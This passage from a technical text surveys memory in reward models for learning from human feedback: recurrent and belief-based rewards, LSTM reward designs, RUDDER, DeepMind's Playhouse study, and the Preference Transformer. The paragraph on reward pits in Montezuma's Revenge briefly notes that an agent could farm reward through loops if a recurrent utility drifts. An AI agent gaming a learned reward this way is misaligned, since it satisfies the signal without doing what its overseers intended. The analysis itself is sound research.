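On nine ordinary games, the recurrent agent did about as well as the DQN on average. Only two differences were statistically significant. The recurrent agent scored higher in Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and lower in BeamRider (3,269 against 6,923). When Hausknecht and Stone took agents trained on the ordinary games and made the screens flicker, both kinds did worse, but the recurrent one kept a larger share of its score. They concluded that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking frames but has no systematic advantage for learning these games.

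Training ran over ten steps at a time and reset the LSTM's hidden state to zero before each stretch, which makes longer dependencies hard to learn. The result therefore shows that an LSTM can recover what a stack of ten screens would contain, but not that it can remember a key for a minute. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) adds that a hidden state of fixed size limits how much information can pass from one step to the next.

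Learning what to remember is also harder for a reward model than it was for these agents, because the model is trained on one comparison per pair of clips, while the agents received the game's score as they played.

The finding about the 49 games suggests that memory would add little to a reward model that tries to recover the score in the standard games. But that finding applies only to complete screens. Christiano and colleagues painted over the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, so four of their frames contained less of the state than four ordinary ones. Hidden information matters to a reward model only if the reward depends on it. For example, a reward model can recognise a lost point in Pong without the ball's speed, even though an agent needs the speed to play.

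Even a clear improvement from a recurrent network would not prove that the frames lacked information. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained agents on simulated robots with some of the measurements hidden. In most of these tasks, recurrent agents with partial information beat memoryless agents that saw every measurement. The memoryless agents already had the missing measurements, so the advantage must come from something else, such as the type of network.

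Tao and colleagues recommend first checking whether giving an agent more of the state improves its performance, while changing as little else as possible. The same check would suit reward models. Before trying an LSTM in the treasure game, a researcher could add a marker for the key to the frame stack and see whether the reward model's predictions improve. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) introduces suitable Atari-style pixel games, each with matching fully and partially observable versions.

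### Rewards defined on beliefs

When observations do not reveal the state, the standard way to summarise a history is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given everything observed and done so far. Suppose the agent has walked through a dark room and has the key with probability 0.5. The game makes the agent's character flash on 80 per cent of steps if it has the key and on 20 per cent if it does not. After one flash, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

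$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

Touching the treasure is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, so its expected reward is now 0.8. In general, for a belief $b$ and an action $a$,

$$r_b(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s, a),$$

where the sum runs over the hidden states $s$. Two histories that end in the same four frames can lead to different beliefs and therefore to different rewards.

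A recurrent network's hidden state can do the same job without listing probabilities. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) cites a proof that a recurrent summary of the past is enough for acting optimally if the next observation and the reward can be predicted from it as well as from the full history.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, worked out how accurately comparisons can determine a belief-based reward. Their method first learns a model of how hidden states change and which observations they produce, using recordings that never show those states. It then updates the belief at each step of both clips in every comparison and fits a reward to the beliefs with the Bradley–Terry model. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so learning it means finding the weights.

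Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the error in these weights is

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho \sqrt N} + \frac{T B \varepsilon}{\sqrt \zeta} + r \sqrt \zeta.$$

The first term comes from estimating $d$ weights from only $N$ comparisons. The second comes from the inexact world model, which makes the beliefs wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average over clips of $T$ steps. The third comes from regularisation of strength $\zeta$, which keeps the problem stable when the comparisons provide little information about some of the weights. $B$ limits the size of the features, and $r$ limits the size of the weights.

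Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term. With the recommended $\zeta$, the other two shrink roughly as the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting that error to a quarter. Past a certain point, improving the world model helps more than collecting more labels.

The quantity $\rho$ describes how much a choice reveals in the worst case. It falls steeply as clips get longer, because their totals can then differ so much that the choice is nearly certain and reveals little. With the feature and weight limits that Zolnouri and Cayci used in their tests, going from 10 to 25 steps makes the first term of the bound about 16 times as large. People need long clips to judge rewards that depend on the past, so the guarantee is weakest where memory matters most. However, this is a worst-case bound, and actual errors can be much smaller.

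### Why the world has to forget

An inexact world model adds a new error to the belief at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci keep these errors from piling up with a mixing condition, which requires the world to forget its past quickly enough:

$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two hidden states. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 if some two hidden states never lead to the same next state. $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the overlap between their observations in the same way. In the paper's four-state example, $\kappa_P$ is 0.71 and $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.32, so $\alpha$ is 0.88. The expected belief error then stays below about eight times the error that a single step can add.

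The treasure game does not meet this condition. During the walk to the treasure, an agent with the key keeps it and an agent without the key does not find one. These two states never mix, so $\kappa_P$ is zero and $\alpha$ is at least 1 whatever the observations are. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee when the agent needs memory to keep track of a lasting fact. The method could still work, since a single clear view of the key could settle the belief for good. Zolnouri and Cayci say the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and acknowledge that it can be too strict when a world is nearly deterministic, as Atari games are.

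The theory also covers only worlds with finitely many hidden states, and the computation needed to update a belief grows with the square of the number of states. An Atari console's 128 bytes of memory can take $2^{1024}$ different values, so nobody could apply the exact method to the raw game. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest grouping states into categories, using approximate updates or training a network to output beliefs directly. Their bound would hold for such a network only if someone could show how accurate its beliefs are.

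Their experiments are synthetic and involve no people or screen images. To test reward learning, they used 20 hidden states, clips of 10 steps and between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. They added belief errors of a chosen size instead of learning a world model. The error in the reward fell as comparisons increased and was generally larger when the beliefs were worse, as the theory predicts.

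### When the hidden state is in the person

In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, where the agent sees the whole state of the environment but the feedback also depends on an internal state of the person, such as how amused or frustrated a reader is by the text so far. The reward at each step is a function $r(s, u, a)$ of the environment's state $s$, the internal state $u$ and the action $a$. The agent never observes $u$. For their main results, they assume that the history of states and actions determines $u$, so a learner can in principle work it out.

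Treating the whole history as the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the history's length. Kausik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a combination lock that clicks after a digit only if every digit so far is correct. With six digits and ten options each, someone who can hear the clicks needs to try at most 60 single digits, while someone who learns only at the end whether the lock has opened may need to try a million combinations. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in attempts if feedback comes only at the end. An algorithm that learns values from the history can avoid it if feedback comes at every digit.

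Comparisons of short clips, like the clicks, give feedback on parts of a run. But whether a digit should click depends on all the earlier digits, so a person who sees only the fourth digit being turned cannot tell. Frequent feedback helps with a history-dependent reward only if the judge knows enough of the history. Kausik and colleagues prove their results for idealised learners, so their work gives reasons to expect that memory will help but does not measure how much it would help a neural network on Atari.

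### The agent needs memory too

A perfect reward model would not be enough for an agent that sees only the last four screens to solve the treasure game. Suppose the agent stands at a junction with the key on the left and the treasure on the right. It should go right if it has the key and left if it does not, but the last four screens are the same in both cases, so it has to follow the same rule. The reward for touching the treasure also looks random to the agent, sometimes 1 and sometimes 0.

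Kausik and colleagues prove that this loss can be large. In their example, the environment starts in state 1 and then moves to state 1 or state 2 at random, whatever the agent does. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if it chose action 2 until state 2 first appeared and only action 1 from then on. An agent with memory can always do this, but one without memory succeeds at most three quarters of the time, even if it knows which step it is on.

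In half of all runs, the third state is state 1. The agent should then choose action 1 if state 2 appeared at the second step, which happens in half of those runs, and action 2 otherwise. The agent cannot tell these cases apart, so whichever action it picks is wrong in a quarter of all runs.

The 2017 agent received the same four-frame stacks as its reward model. Making only the reward model recurrent would have given the agent more accurate rewards, but for events it could not connect to their causes. The agent needs either its own memory or, as in Early and colleagues' work, access to the reward model's memory.

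Memory in the reward model also complicates learning from stored play. The 2018 agent recalculated the reward of an old step whenever it reused that step, which is easy when four frames determine the reward. With a recurrent reward model, it would have to rerun the model on everything that led up to the step, or store a hidden state that goes out of date each time the reward model changes.

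## Recurrent reward models

A recurrent reward model predicts each reward from the current step and its hidden state, which stores information from the run so far. In the treasure game, the hidden state would only need to hold one number, which is 0 until the agent picks up the key and 1 from then on.

### Remembering the key

Early and colleagues write the rule for the hidden state $h$ and the reward $r$ as

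$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is what the model observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $\delta$ is the function that updates the memory. In the treasure game, $\delta$ outputs 1 if the agent is standing on the key and otherwise repeats the old value. $R$ outputs $h_{t+1}$ at the treasure and 0 everywhere else. Two runs that end in the same four screens can now reach the treasure with different memories, so one earns 1 and the other 0.

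Someone who knew the game could write both functions by hand, but a reward model has to learn them, and the memory's starting value, from labels. The beliefs that Zolnouri and Cayci use are also a memory of this kind, but Bayes' rule determines how they change. An LSTM has to learn its update rule, and its hidden state need not correspond to any probability.

At the core of an LSTM is a stored value $c$, which changes at each step according to

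$$c_{t+1} = f_t\, c_t + i_t\, \tilde c_t.$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate new content. To keep the key in memory, the network has to raise the input gate when the agent picks up the key and then hold the forget gate close to 1.

Remembering the pickup is hard to learn if the key only matters much later. Suppose the agent takes 45 steps from the key to the treasure. When the predicted reward at the treasure is wrong, the correction has to pass back through 45 updates to reach the pickup, and on the most direct path each update multiplies it by the forget gate. With a forget gate of 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the correction reaches the pickup ($0.9^{45} \approx 0.009$). With 0.99, about 64 per cent does.

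### Three ways to read a reward from an LSTM

Early and colleagues trained their reward models on the returns of complete runs, not on comparisons. A program computed each return from the true reward, and the model had to learn how much each step had contributed. Training minimised the squared difference between the true and predicted returns.

The three LSTM designs share a feature extractor, which turns each observation and action into a list of features, and a head network, which turns its input into a single number. They differ in what the head network receives and in what its output means.

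In the oldest design, which they took from earlier work on other problems, the LSTM reads the whole run and the head network predicts the return from the final hidden state. This gives no reward for individual steps. Early and colleagues recovered one afterwards by applying the head network to the hidden state at every step, treating each output as the return so far, and subtracting neighbouring values:

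$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_0 = 0.$$

The training loss depends only on the network's last partial return, so the individual rewards can be wrong. Suppose a run of three steps has true rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the network's partial returns are 3, −4 and 1. The last one is correct, so the loss is zero, but the predicted rewards, which are the differences between successive partial returns, are 3, −7 and 5.

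The second design treats the head network's output at each step as the reward for that step and adds up these rewards to predict the return. Training then corrects the same rewards that the agent will later receive.

In both of these designs, the head network receives only the hidden state, so the hidden state has to encode the current position as well as past events. The third design adds a skip connection that sends the current step's features directly to the head network. In the treasure game, the LSTM then only has to remember the key, because the skip connection provides the agent's position.

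For comparison, a memoryless model passed each step's features straight to the head network and added up the results. The standard Atari reward model works the same way, except that it starts from images.

Early and colleagues considered Transformers but thought them an unnatural fit for this problem, because a Transformer doesn't carry a hidden state forward in time.

### Five tasks with something missing

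The first four tasks take place on a small square map. At each of 100 steps, the agent moves up, down, left or right or stays put, and the reward model receives the agent's two coordinates and its action. The fifth task is a harder version of Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent controls a spacecraft's engines.

| Task | What the observation leaves out | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The time | −1 per step in the treasure zone up to step 50, then +1 |
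| Moving | Where the treasure zone is | +1 per step in the zone, which slides left and right |
| Key | Whether the agent has the key | +1 per step in the treasure zone with the key |
| Charger | The charge level | The charge level, for each step in the treasure zone |
| Lunar Lander | Time already spent on the pad | Landing for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering |

In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the level, up to a maximum of 1, so the agent has to divide its time between charging and collecting. If travel leaves 94 steps for both, the best plan is to charge for 47 steps and then collect 0.94 on each of the other 47, for a return of about 44. A network that stored only whether the agent had visited the charging zone could not learn this.

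For each map task, Early and colleagues generated runs of random play and kept 5,000 that covered a wide range of outcomes, discarding surplus runs of common kinds. In Key, half the runs they kept reached the treasure with the key. Random play would not normally produce so many successes, and selecting the runs required knowing what the hidden information was.

The next table gives the mean squared errors on new runs for three of the tasks, averaged over ten trained models.

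| Reward model | Timer: return | Timer: reward | Key: return | Key: reward | Charger: return | Charger: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 | 0.217 | 7.76 | 0.011 | 7.78 | 0.025 |
| LSTM, difference of partial returns | 3.15 | 101.8 | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.037 |
| LSTM, reward at each step | 7.31 | 0.263 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| LSTM with skip connection | 0.61 | 0.073 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

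Memory clearly helped the models predict returns on these three tasks. All three LSTMs did much better than the memoryless model, whose typical error in Timer was about 11 points, compared with less than 1 for the LSTM with the skip connection.

Good return predictions did not guarantee good rewards. In Timer, the first LSTM design came fairly close to the true return, but its rewards were off by about 10, when the true rewards are −1, 0 or 1. Every training run in this task had 100 steps, so the network was never trained to give correct outputs after 30 or 60 steps.

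The second design also predicted individual rewards slightly less accurately than the memoryless model in Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander. A model that cannot track time can keep its average error fairly low by predicting a reward near zero in the treasure zone. Only the LSTM with the skip connection had a lower reward error than the memoryless model on all five tasks, and in Lunar Lander the difference was tiny.

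Lunar Lander was also difficult because about half of the trained LSTMs got stuck at a poor solution. The reported errors for this task cover only the best five of every ten models. The stuck models tended to predict many negative rewards and balance them with overly large positive ones. Early and colleagues knew that the true rewards were never negative and designed the output layer to discourage negative predictions, but this only partly solved the problem. With human feedback, a designer would not usually know the sign of the true rewards.

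### Giving the memory to the agent

Early and colleagues placed the trained LSTM between the agent and its environment because the agent needs the memory too. At each step, the LSTM updates its hidden state and computes the reward. The agent receives this reward and its usual observation with the hidden state appended. In the Key task, the agent gets its two coordinates plus two hidden-state values that show whether it has the key. The hidden state returns to its learned starting value at the start of each episode.

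Including the reward model's hidden state in the observation lets an ordinary agent without memory solve the task, because the reward then depends only on what the agent can observe. The experiments used a DQN for the map tasks and another standard algorithm for Lunar Lander.

Agents that received the true reward but no hidden state did poorly, so an accurate reward was not enough. Of the agents trained with learned rewards, those using the LSTM with the skip connection did best and were the only ones that reliably learned to hover in Lunar Lander. They earned about 200 points from hovering, while agents trained with the other two LSTMs almost never earned any.

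In Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents beat agents that received both the true reward and the true hidden information. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state was easier for the agent to use and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped. Scale may also have mattered, because the true hidden information in these two tasks was a raw count of steps, up to 100 or 50, placed next to much smaller numbers such as coordinates between 0 and 1. An LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, which is easier for a neural network to handle. In the other three tasks, the true information was already on a small scale, and the learned version had no such advantage.

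The team used only two numbers for the hidden state because they knew two would be enough, and this let them plot it. For the LSTM with the skip connection, the points in Key formed separate groups with and without the key. In Timer, the same model's points formed a curve ordered by time, with a gap around step 50, when the reward changes sign. On a video game, nobody would know in advance how many numbers the memory needs, and the plots would be much harder to read.

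### From returns to comparisons, and from coordinates to images

To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped the return labels of some runs. They left out Lunar Lander because training took too long. On every measure except the reward error in Timer, the LSTM with the skip connection did better than the memoryless model trained on perfect labels until at least 30 per cent of the LSTM's labels were swapped. The result is encouraging, but the swaps were random, whereas people's mistakes probably depend on what they are watching.

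None of these experiments involved people, and the labels were exact returns, which are much more informative than comparisons. Early and colleagues left human labels and image inputs, such as Atari frames, to future work. The Preference Transformer paper later used an LSTM trained on human comparisons as a baseline.

Switching to comparisons is simple in principle for an LSTM that predicts a reward at each step. Training sums the predictions in each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry model, as before. Choosing the hidden state at the start of a clip is harder. A complete run starts from the learned initial value, but a clip from the middle of a game follows many events that the viewer has not seen. If the hidden state is reset at the start of the clip, the predictions can't reflect whether the agent already has the key. The alternative is to run the model from the start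 of the game, but then it uses information that the viewer didn't have.

Images would also make learning harder. In the map tasks, the network only had to detect when two coordinates entered a rectangle. On Atari, it would have to learn from the same labels what a key looks like, that touching it matters, and that it should remember the event.

Early and colleagues also assume that the hidden information depends on what happens in the environment but never affects it. Their approach therefore covers a key that only changes the reward at the treasure, but not one that also opens doors, because having that key affects where the agent can go.

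### RUDDER: an LSTM on Atari screens

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) had already used an LSTM to produce rewards from Atari images, but its aim was to deal with delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, the pins fall well after the player steers the ball. The method moves the reward back to the moment that made it likely.

RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict at every step, from what has happened so far, the final return of the episode. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction. Suppose the LSTM predicts a return of 0.2 at the start of the treasure game, 0.6 once the agent has the key, and 1.0 when it reaches the treasure. The agent then gets 0.2 at the start, 0.4 for the key and 0.4 for the treasure, which add up to the true return of 1. If the final prediction is wrong, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference, so every episode keeps its original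 total reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged.

RUDDER's calculation resembles the first design of Early and colleagues, with two important differences. RUDDER trains the LSTM to predict well at every step, so training also constrains the intermediate values. Those values estimate the final return rather than the points collected so far. Picking up the key earns a reward in RUDDER because it makes treasure more likely, although the game awards no points for it. This reward changes during training because the key's effect on the chance of getting treasure depends on how well the agent plays.

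An LSTM suits this calculation because it can keep its memory unchanged when nothing important happens. The prediction then stays the same, and the reward is zero. A memoryless network predicts the return from each screen separately, so small fluctuations in its predictions become false rewards. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER on a small task, describes an LSTM with eight input numbers and 16 hidden units. Its forget and output gates are switched off, and without a forget gate, stored information cannot fade.

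The LSTM can also fail to credit an earlier action when later screens still show its result. If the final screen shows the treasure, for example, the LSTM can predict the return from that screen alone and give no credit to getting the key. RUDDER therefore gives the LSTM the pixel-by-pixel difference between consecutive frames, which highlights what has just changed. On Atari, it also gives the LSTM the current frame.

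Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games by comparing agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with and without it. Training lasted 200 million game frames, and the scores are averages over three runs. The agent with RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and ended with the higher score in 29, only a little over half. The improvement was much clearer in four games the team chose for their delayed rewards.

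| Game | What the delayed points are for | Delay in frames | PPO with RUDDER | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Hitting the pins | 200 | 192 | 56 |
| Solaris | Navigating the map | 122 | 1,827 | 616 |
| Venture | Finding treasure | 150 | 1,350 | 820 |
| Seaquest | Collecting divers | 272 | 4,770 | 1,616 |

Each delay is far longer than the 16 raw frames that a standard stack covers. The LSTM handled sequences of up to 500 frames, long enough to connect these rewards to their causes. The team warns that RUDDER can perform poorly on extremely long sequences, adds training time without benefit when rewards come promptly, and may introduce misleading rewards.

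RUDDER learns from returns computed from the game's own score, without human comparisons. It shows that an LSTM can link Atari events hundreds of frames apart when it is given each episode's exact return. In Seaquest, agents trained on comparisons had undervalued the divers. RUDDER scored higher in that game, but this doesn't show that an LSTM would have learned the divers' value from comparisons.

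### Judging two moments of one recording

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, tested recurrent reward models with human feedback on a much larger scale. It used the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player sets tasks and another carries them out. The first player might type "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom" or ask how many chairs there are. The second moves around, handles objects and types replies. Episodes last five minutes and usually contain several instructions.

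Two such episodes are awkward to compare because they may take place in different rooms, with different instructions and conversations, and even two that start alike soon diverge. Abramson and colleagues instead had people compare moments within a single episode. Raters watched a recording from the second player's viewpoint, could move backwards and forwards through it, and marked moments of clear progress or clear error. They would mark picking up the orange duck as progress, for example, and wandering into the wrong room as an error. The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The 2017 Atari experiments with human raters had used 5,500 comparisons per game.

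The raters saw far more history than someone judging a 1.7-second clip. Because they had seen the question, they could mark a correct answer as progress even if the player had spent a minute looking around the house before giving it. Their marks could teach a network to use events from much earlier in the episode.

The reward model reads images and dialogue but not the player's movements as actions, so for movement it is an observation-only model. The player's replies are part of the dialogue, which lets the model judge them directly. It processes each step in four stages:

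1. A residual network (ResNet), a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, turns the image into features.
2. A table of learned values turns each word or word piece into a vector.
3. An eight-layer Transformer combines the image and language features of that step, for example by connecting the word "duck" to the part of the image that shows one.
4. An LSTM combines the result with its memory of earlier steps, and a small final network outputs a single number, the utility.

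The Transformer processes information within each step, and the LSTM carries it across steps. Apart from the final network, the reward model has the same architecture as the agent, which has 71 million parameters. The Atari reward network had about 64,500.

### How the marks train the model

The utility $U_t$ estimates how well the episode has gone up to time $t$. Abramson and colleagues call their training rule the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model, because it applies the familiar formula to two times in the same episode. For every pair of times $t_1 < t_2$, the loss depends on the marks between them:

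| Marks between the two times | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})$ |
| Only negative | $-\ln \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2})$ |
| None | $C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2$ |
| Both kinds | The pair does not count |

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $C$ sets the weight of the third rule. The first two rules push the utility up across a positive mark and down across a negative one. The third keeps it steady where there are no marks. A pair with both kinds of mark is left out because the marks don't show whether the progress outweighed the error.

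One mark affects many pairs. In a stretch of 100 steps with a single positive mark after step 60, $60 \times 40 = 2{,}400$ pairs have one time on each side of the mark, and the later time is preferred in all of them. The other 2,550 pairs lie entirely before or after the mark, and the third rule pulls the two utilities in each pair together. Training thus favours a utility that stays flat, rises around the mark and stays flat again.

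The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t.$$

Suppose the instruction is to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. The utility is 0.2 before the agent picks up the roll, 0.9 while it holds the roll, and 0.4 after it drops the roll on the floor. The rewards are $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ for picking it up and $0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$ for dropping it. They add up to 0.2, the difference between the last utility and the first.

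If raters marked both events correctly, the model gives the first mark a probability of $\sigma(0.7) = 0.67$ and the second $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. The losses are 0.40 and 0.47, so further training would widen both gaps.

Ordinary comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the reward. Here the constant is in the utility instead, and it cancels when the reward is calculated as a difference in utility. The constant can differ between episodes because training never compares one episode with another. The drawback is that the utilities cannot reliably rank two separate episodes.

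Using differences in utility as the reward also discourages loops like the reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent should lose as much reward walking away from a ladder as it gained walking towards it. This works only if the utility returns to its old value. A recurrent model's output can depend on the whole history, so the utility could be higher on the agent's second approach to the ladder than on its first, and the loop would then produce a net gain in reward.

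### Extra training for the reward model

Abramson and colleagues started the reward model from the weights of an agent that had already learned to imitate human players, so it did not have to learn from the marks what a duck or a shelf looks like. While training it on the marks, they also trained it, with equal weight, to predict what a human player would do next and to tell whether an image and a piece of text come from the same episode.

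To add examples of failure, they altered about a third of the episodes during training. They either swapped the instruction for one from another episode, so that sensible behaviour no longer matched the request, or replaced something the player said with an unrelated remark. This makes the reward model less likely to score skilful movement highly regardless of the instruction.

A second kind of reward model predicted the marks directly. At each step, it gave the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, and the agent received 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained only by imitation, but significantly worse than those trained with changes in utility.

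### What the agents learned

Training started from the imitation-trained agent, which continued to imitate human players while reinforcement learning raised its predicted reward. Abramson and colleagues could not keep people online throughout training, so they replayed recorded instructions. The software restored the house to its state in a recording and repeated what the human had typed and done, while the agent acted freely.

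In live tests with people, the resulting agent succeeded in 89 per cent of interactions, which the paper reports as both 92 and 93 per cent of the human success rate. The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone, finished its tasks sooner, and succeeded about twice as often on a scripted test of placing one object next to another.

The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged them on 162 scenarios taken from real interactions. The learned reward covered much more of what people ask for than the hand-written rewards.

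Further labelling also helped on a tower-building task. The team collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the training. The agent improved in both rounds and scored higher than human players after the second. As on Atari, new feedback on the agent's latest behaviour kept the reward model useful, although this was tested on only one task.

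None of these results isolates the effect of the LSTM, because both kinds of reward model contained one and Abramson and colleagues did not report a version without it. The study also differs from the Atari experiments in its house environment, number of labels, pretrained weights and way of collecting feedback. It shows that a large recurrent reward model can learn from images and human judgements, but not how much its memory contributed.

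### Replayed instructions and local judgements

A recording of a human cannot respond to the agent. If the agent asks "the white or the red one?", the recording continues with whatever the person said to the original player. The agent therefore gets little useful practice in conversation, which may be one reason it improved less at answering questions than at moving things. It can also train only on instructions that somebody has already given.

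Abramson and colleagues tried replacing the recordings with a second agent trained to imitate the people who set the tasks. In live tests, agents trained this way did about as well as those trained on the recordings. They did significantly worse on the difficult scenarios but equally well on an easier set.

The marks favour short-term progress, because a rater can easily see that a player has dropped something but may not recognise the first step of a long plan. Every mark counts the same, whether the player has picked up one block or finished the tower. If raters often mark an action as an error, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, a player who must take a tower apart to rebuild it properly may get several negative marks first. Memory in the reward model does not help if raters judge each moment without considering what it leads to.

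### Recurrent memory and its alternatives since 2025

Robotics researchers have adopted a similar comparison of earlier and later moments. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes Robo-Dopamine's General Reward Model, which takes the states before and after a movement and outputs a signed amount of progress. The system chains these amounts to track the whole task. Measured progress can therefore fall when a robot drops an object, as in the Playhouse. However, a model given only two states can't take account of an earlier event that left no visible trace.

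The survey also describes how a network can predict progress well from elapsed time alone, because later moments in most successful recordings are better than earlier ones. When researchers tested cases where time passed without progress, or where the robot undid something it had achieved, most of the models' predictions still tracked elapsed time. A recurrent reward model could learn this shortcut too, since an LSTM can easily count steps. The negative marks and the rule for unmarked stretches in the Playhouse discourage it.

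Most tests of such models would not show whether they remember anything because, according to *ProgressCompass* (2026), they mostly use tasks where the current observation already shows how far the robot has got. On long tasks, a model that reads the raw history "gets lost", so a longer input is evidently not enough if the model cannot pick out the events that matter.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from scores people give at the end of each episode, choosing from several categories. Such a score can reflect the order of events because the person has seen the entire episode. It resembles the return labels of Early and colleagues but is coarser and closer to what a person could provide.

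*RLAF* (2025) replaces the person with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as the agent completes parts of a task. In the treasure game, it would have one state for "no key" and another for "key". The automaton ranks stretches of play by how many subtasks the agent has completed and how close it is to the next, and the agent learns a reward from these rankings. The method worked in grid worlds and in tasks with continuous movement. Someone must specify in advance which events matter, whereas an LSTM is supposed to learn this.

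Memoryless reward models are still used alongside these methods. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips and give reasons for their choices, but the reward model still scores each step and adds up the scores. *MAPL* (2026), which trains walking robots, uses a Transformer instead of an LSTM. It reduces each run to a few evenly spaced states, so a short input can show a long-term trend, but it may skip a brief, decisive event.

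## The Preference Transformer

The LSTM reward models used earlier steps to compute the reward at each step, but they still scored a run by adding up its rewards with equal weight. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a Transformer to compute each step's reward from everything in the clip so far, and scores the clip by a weighted sum in which some steps count more than others.

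Kim and colleagues argue that people judge clips in this way. Like Early and colleagues, they note that earlier events can influence how a viewer judges later ones, and they add that people are very sensitive to remarkable moments. They cite an eye-tracking study in which video game players reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more often in situations that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

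### How the network reads a clip

The experiments use simulated robots, and each clip lasts 100 steps, or about three seconds. Each step consists of a state, a list of numbers describing the robot's position and movement, and an action, a list of motor commands. A learned linear layer turns each state and each action into a vector of 256 numbers, so the network receives 200 vectors per clip. To mark when each step occurred, the network adds the same learned position vector to that step's state and action vectors.

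The vectors then enter a causal Transformer layer, the same type that GPT language models use. For every item in the sequence, the layer computes a query and a key. The better one item's query matches another's key, the more the second item contributes to the new representation of the first. A causal mask removes contributions from later items, so the layer's output for step $t$, written $x_t$, summarises only steps 1 to $t$.

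In the treasure game, the output for the treasure step could directly use the step where the agent picked up the key, without the 45 updates that an LSTM needs.

A second attention layer turns each $x_t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a single number $\hat r_t$, the predicted reward. Because $x_t$ contains nothing from the future, neither does the reward. But this layer has no mask, so every query meets every key in the clip, including later ones. Step $i$ gives step $t$ the share

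$$a_{it} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the clip. The weight of step $t$ is the average share it receives:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}.$$

For a clip of three steps, the shares might look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares given by step 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shares given by step 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
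| Shares given by step 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight (average of the column) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the weights do too. A weight depends on the whole clip. If a robot stumbles, the reward for the stumble depends only on what came before, but its weight can also depend on whether the robot falls over afterwards.

### Predicting a choice

The score of a clip is the weighted sum of its rewards, and the difference between two scores gives the probability of preference through the Bradley–Terry model:

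$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \hat r_t, \qquad \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Suppose the three steps above have predicted rewards of 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The score is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.02 + 1.20 - 0.10 = 1.12.$$

If another clip scores 0.40, the difference is 0.72, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is about 67 per cent.

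Kim and colleagues point out that the standard formula is a special case of theirs, in which every weight is 1 and the reward doesn't depend on history. The network's weights, however, add up to 1, so equal weights give the average reward of a clip instead of the sum. This makes no real difference for clips of equal length, because the network can compensate by predicting larger rewards.

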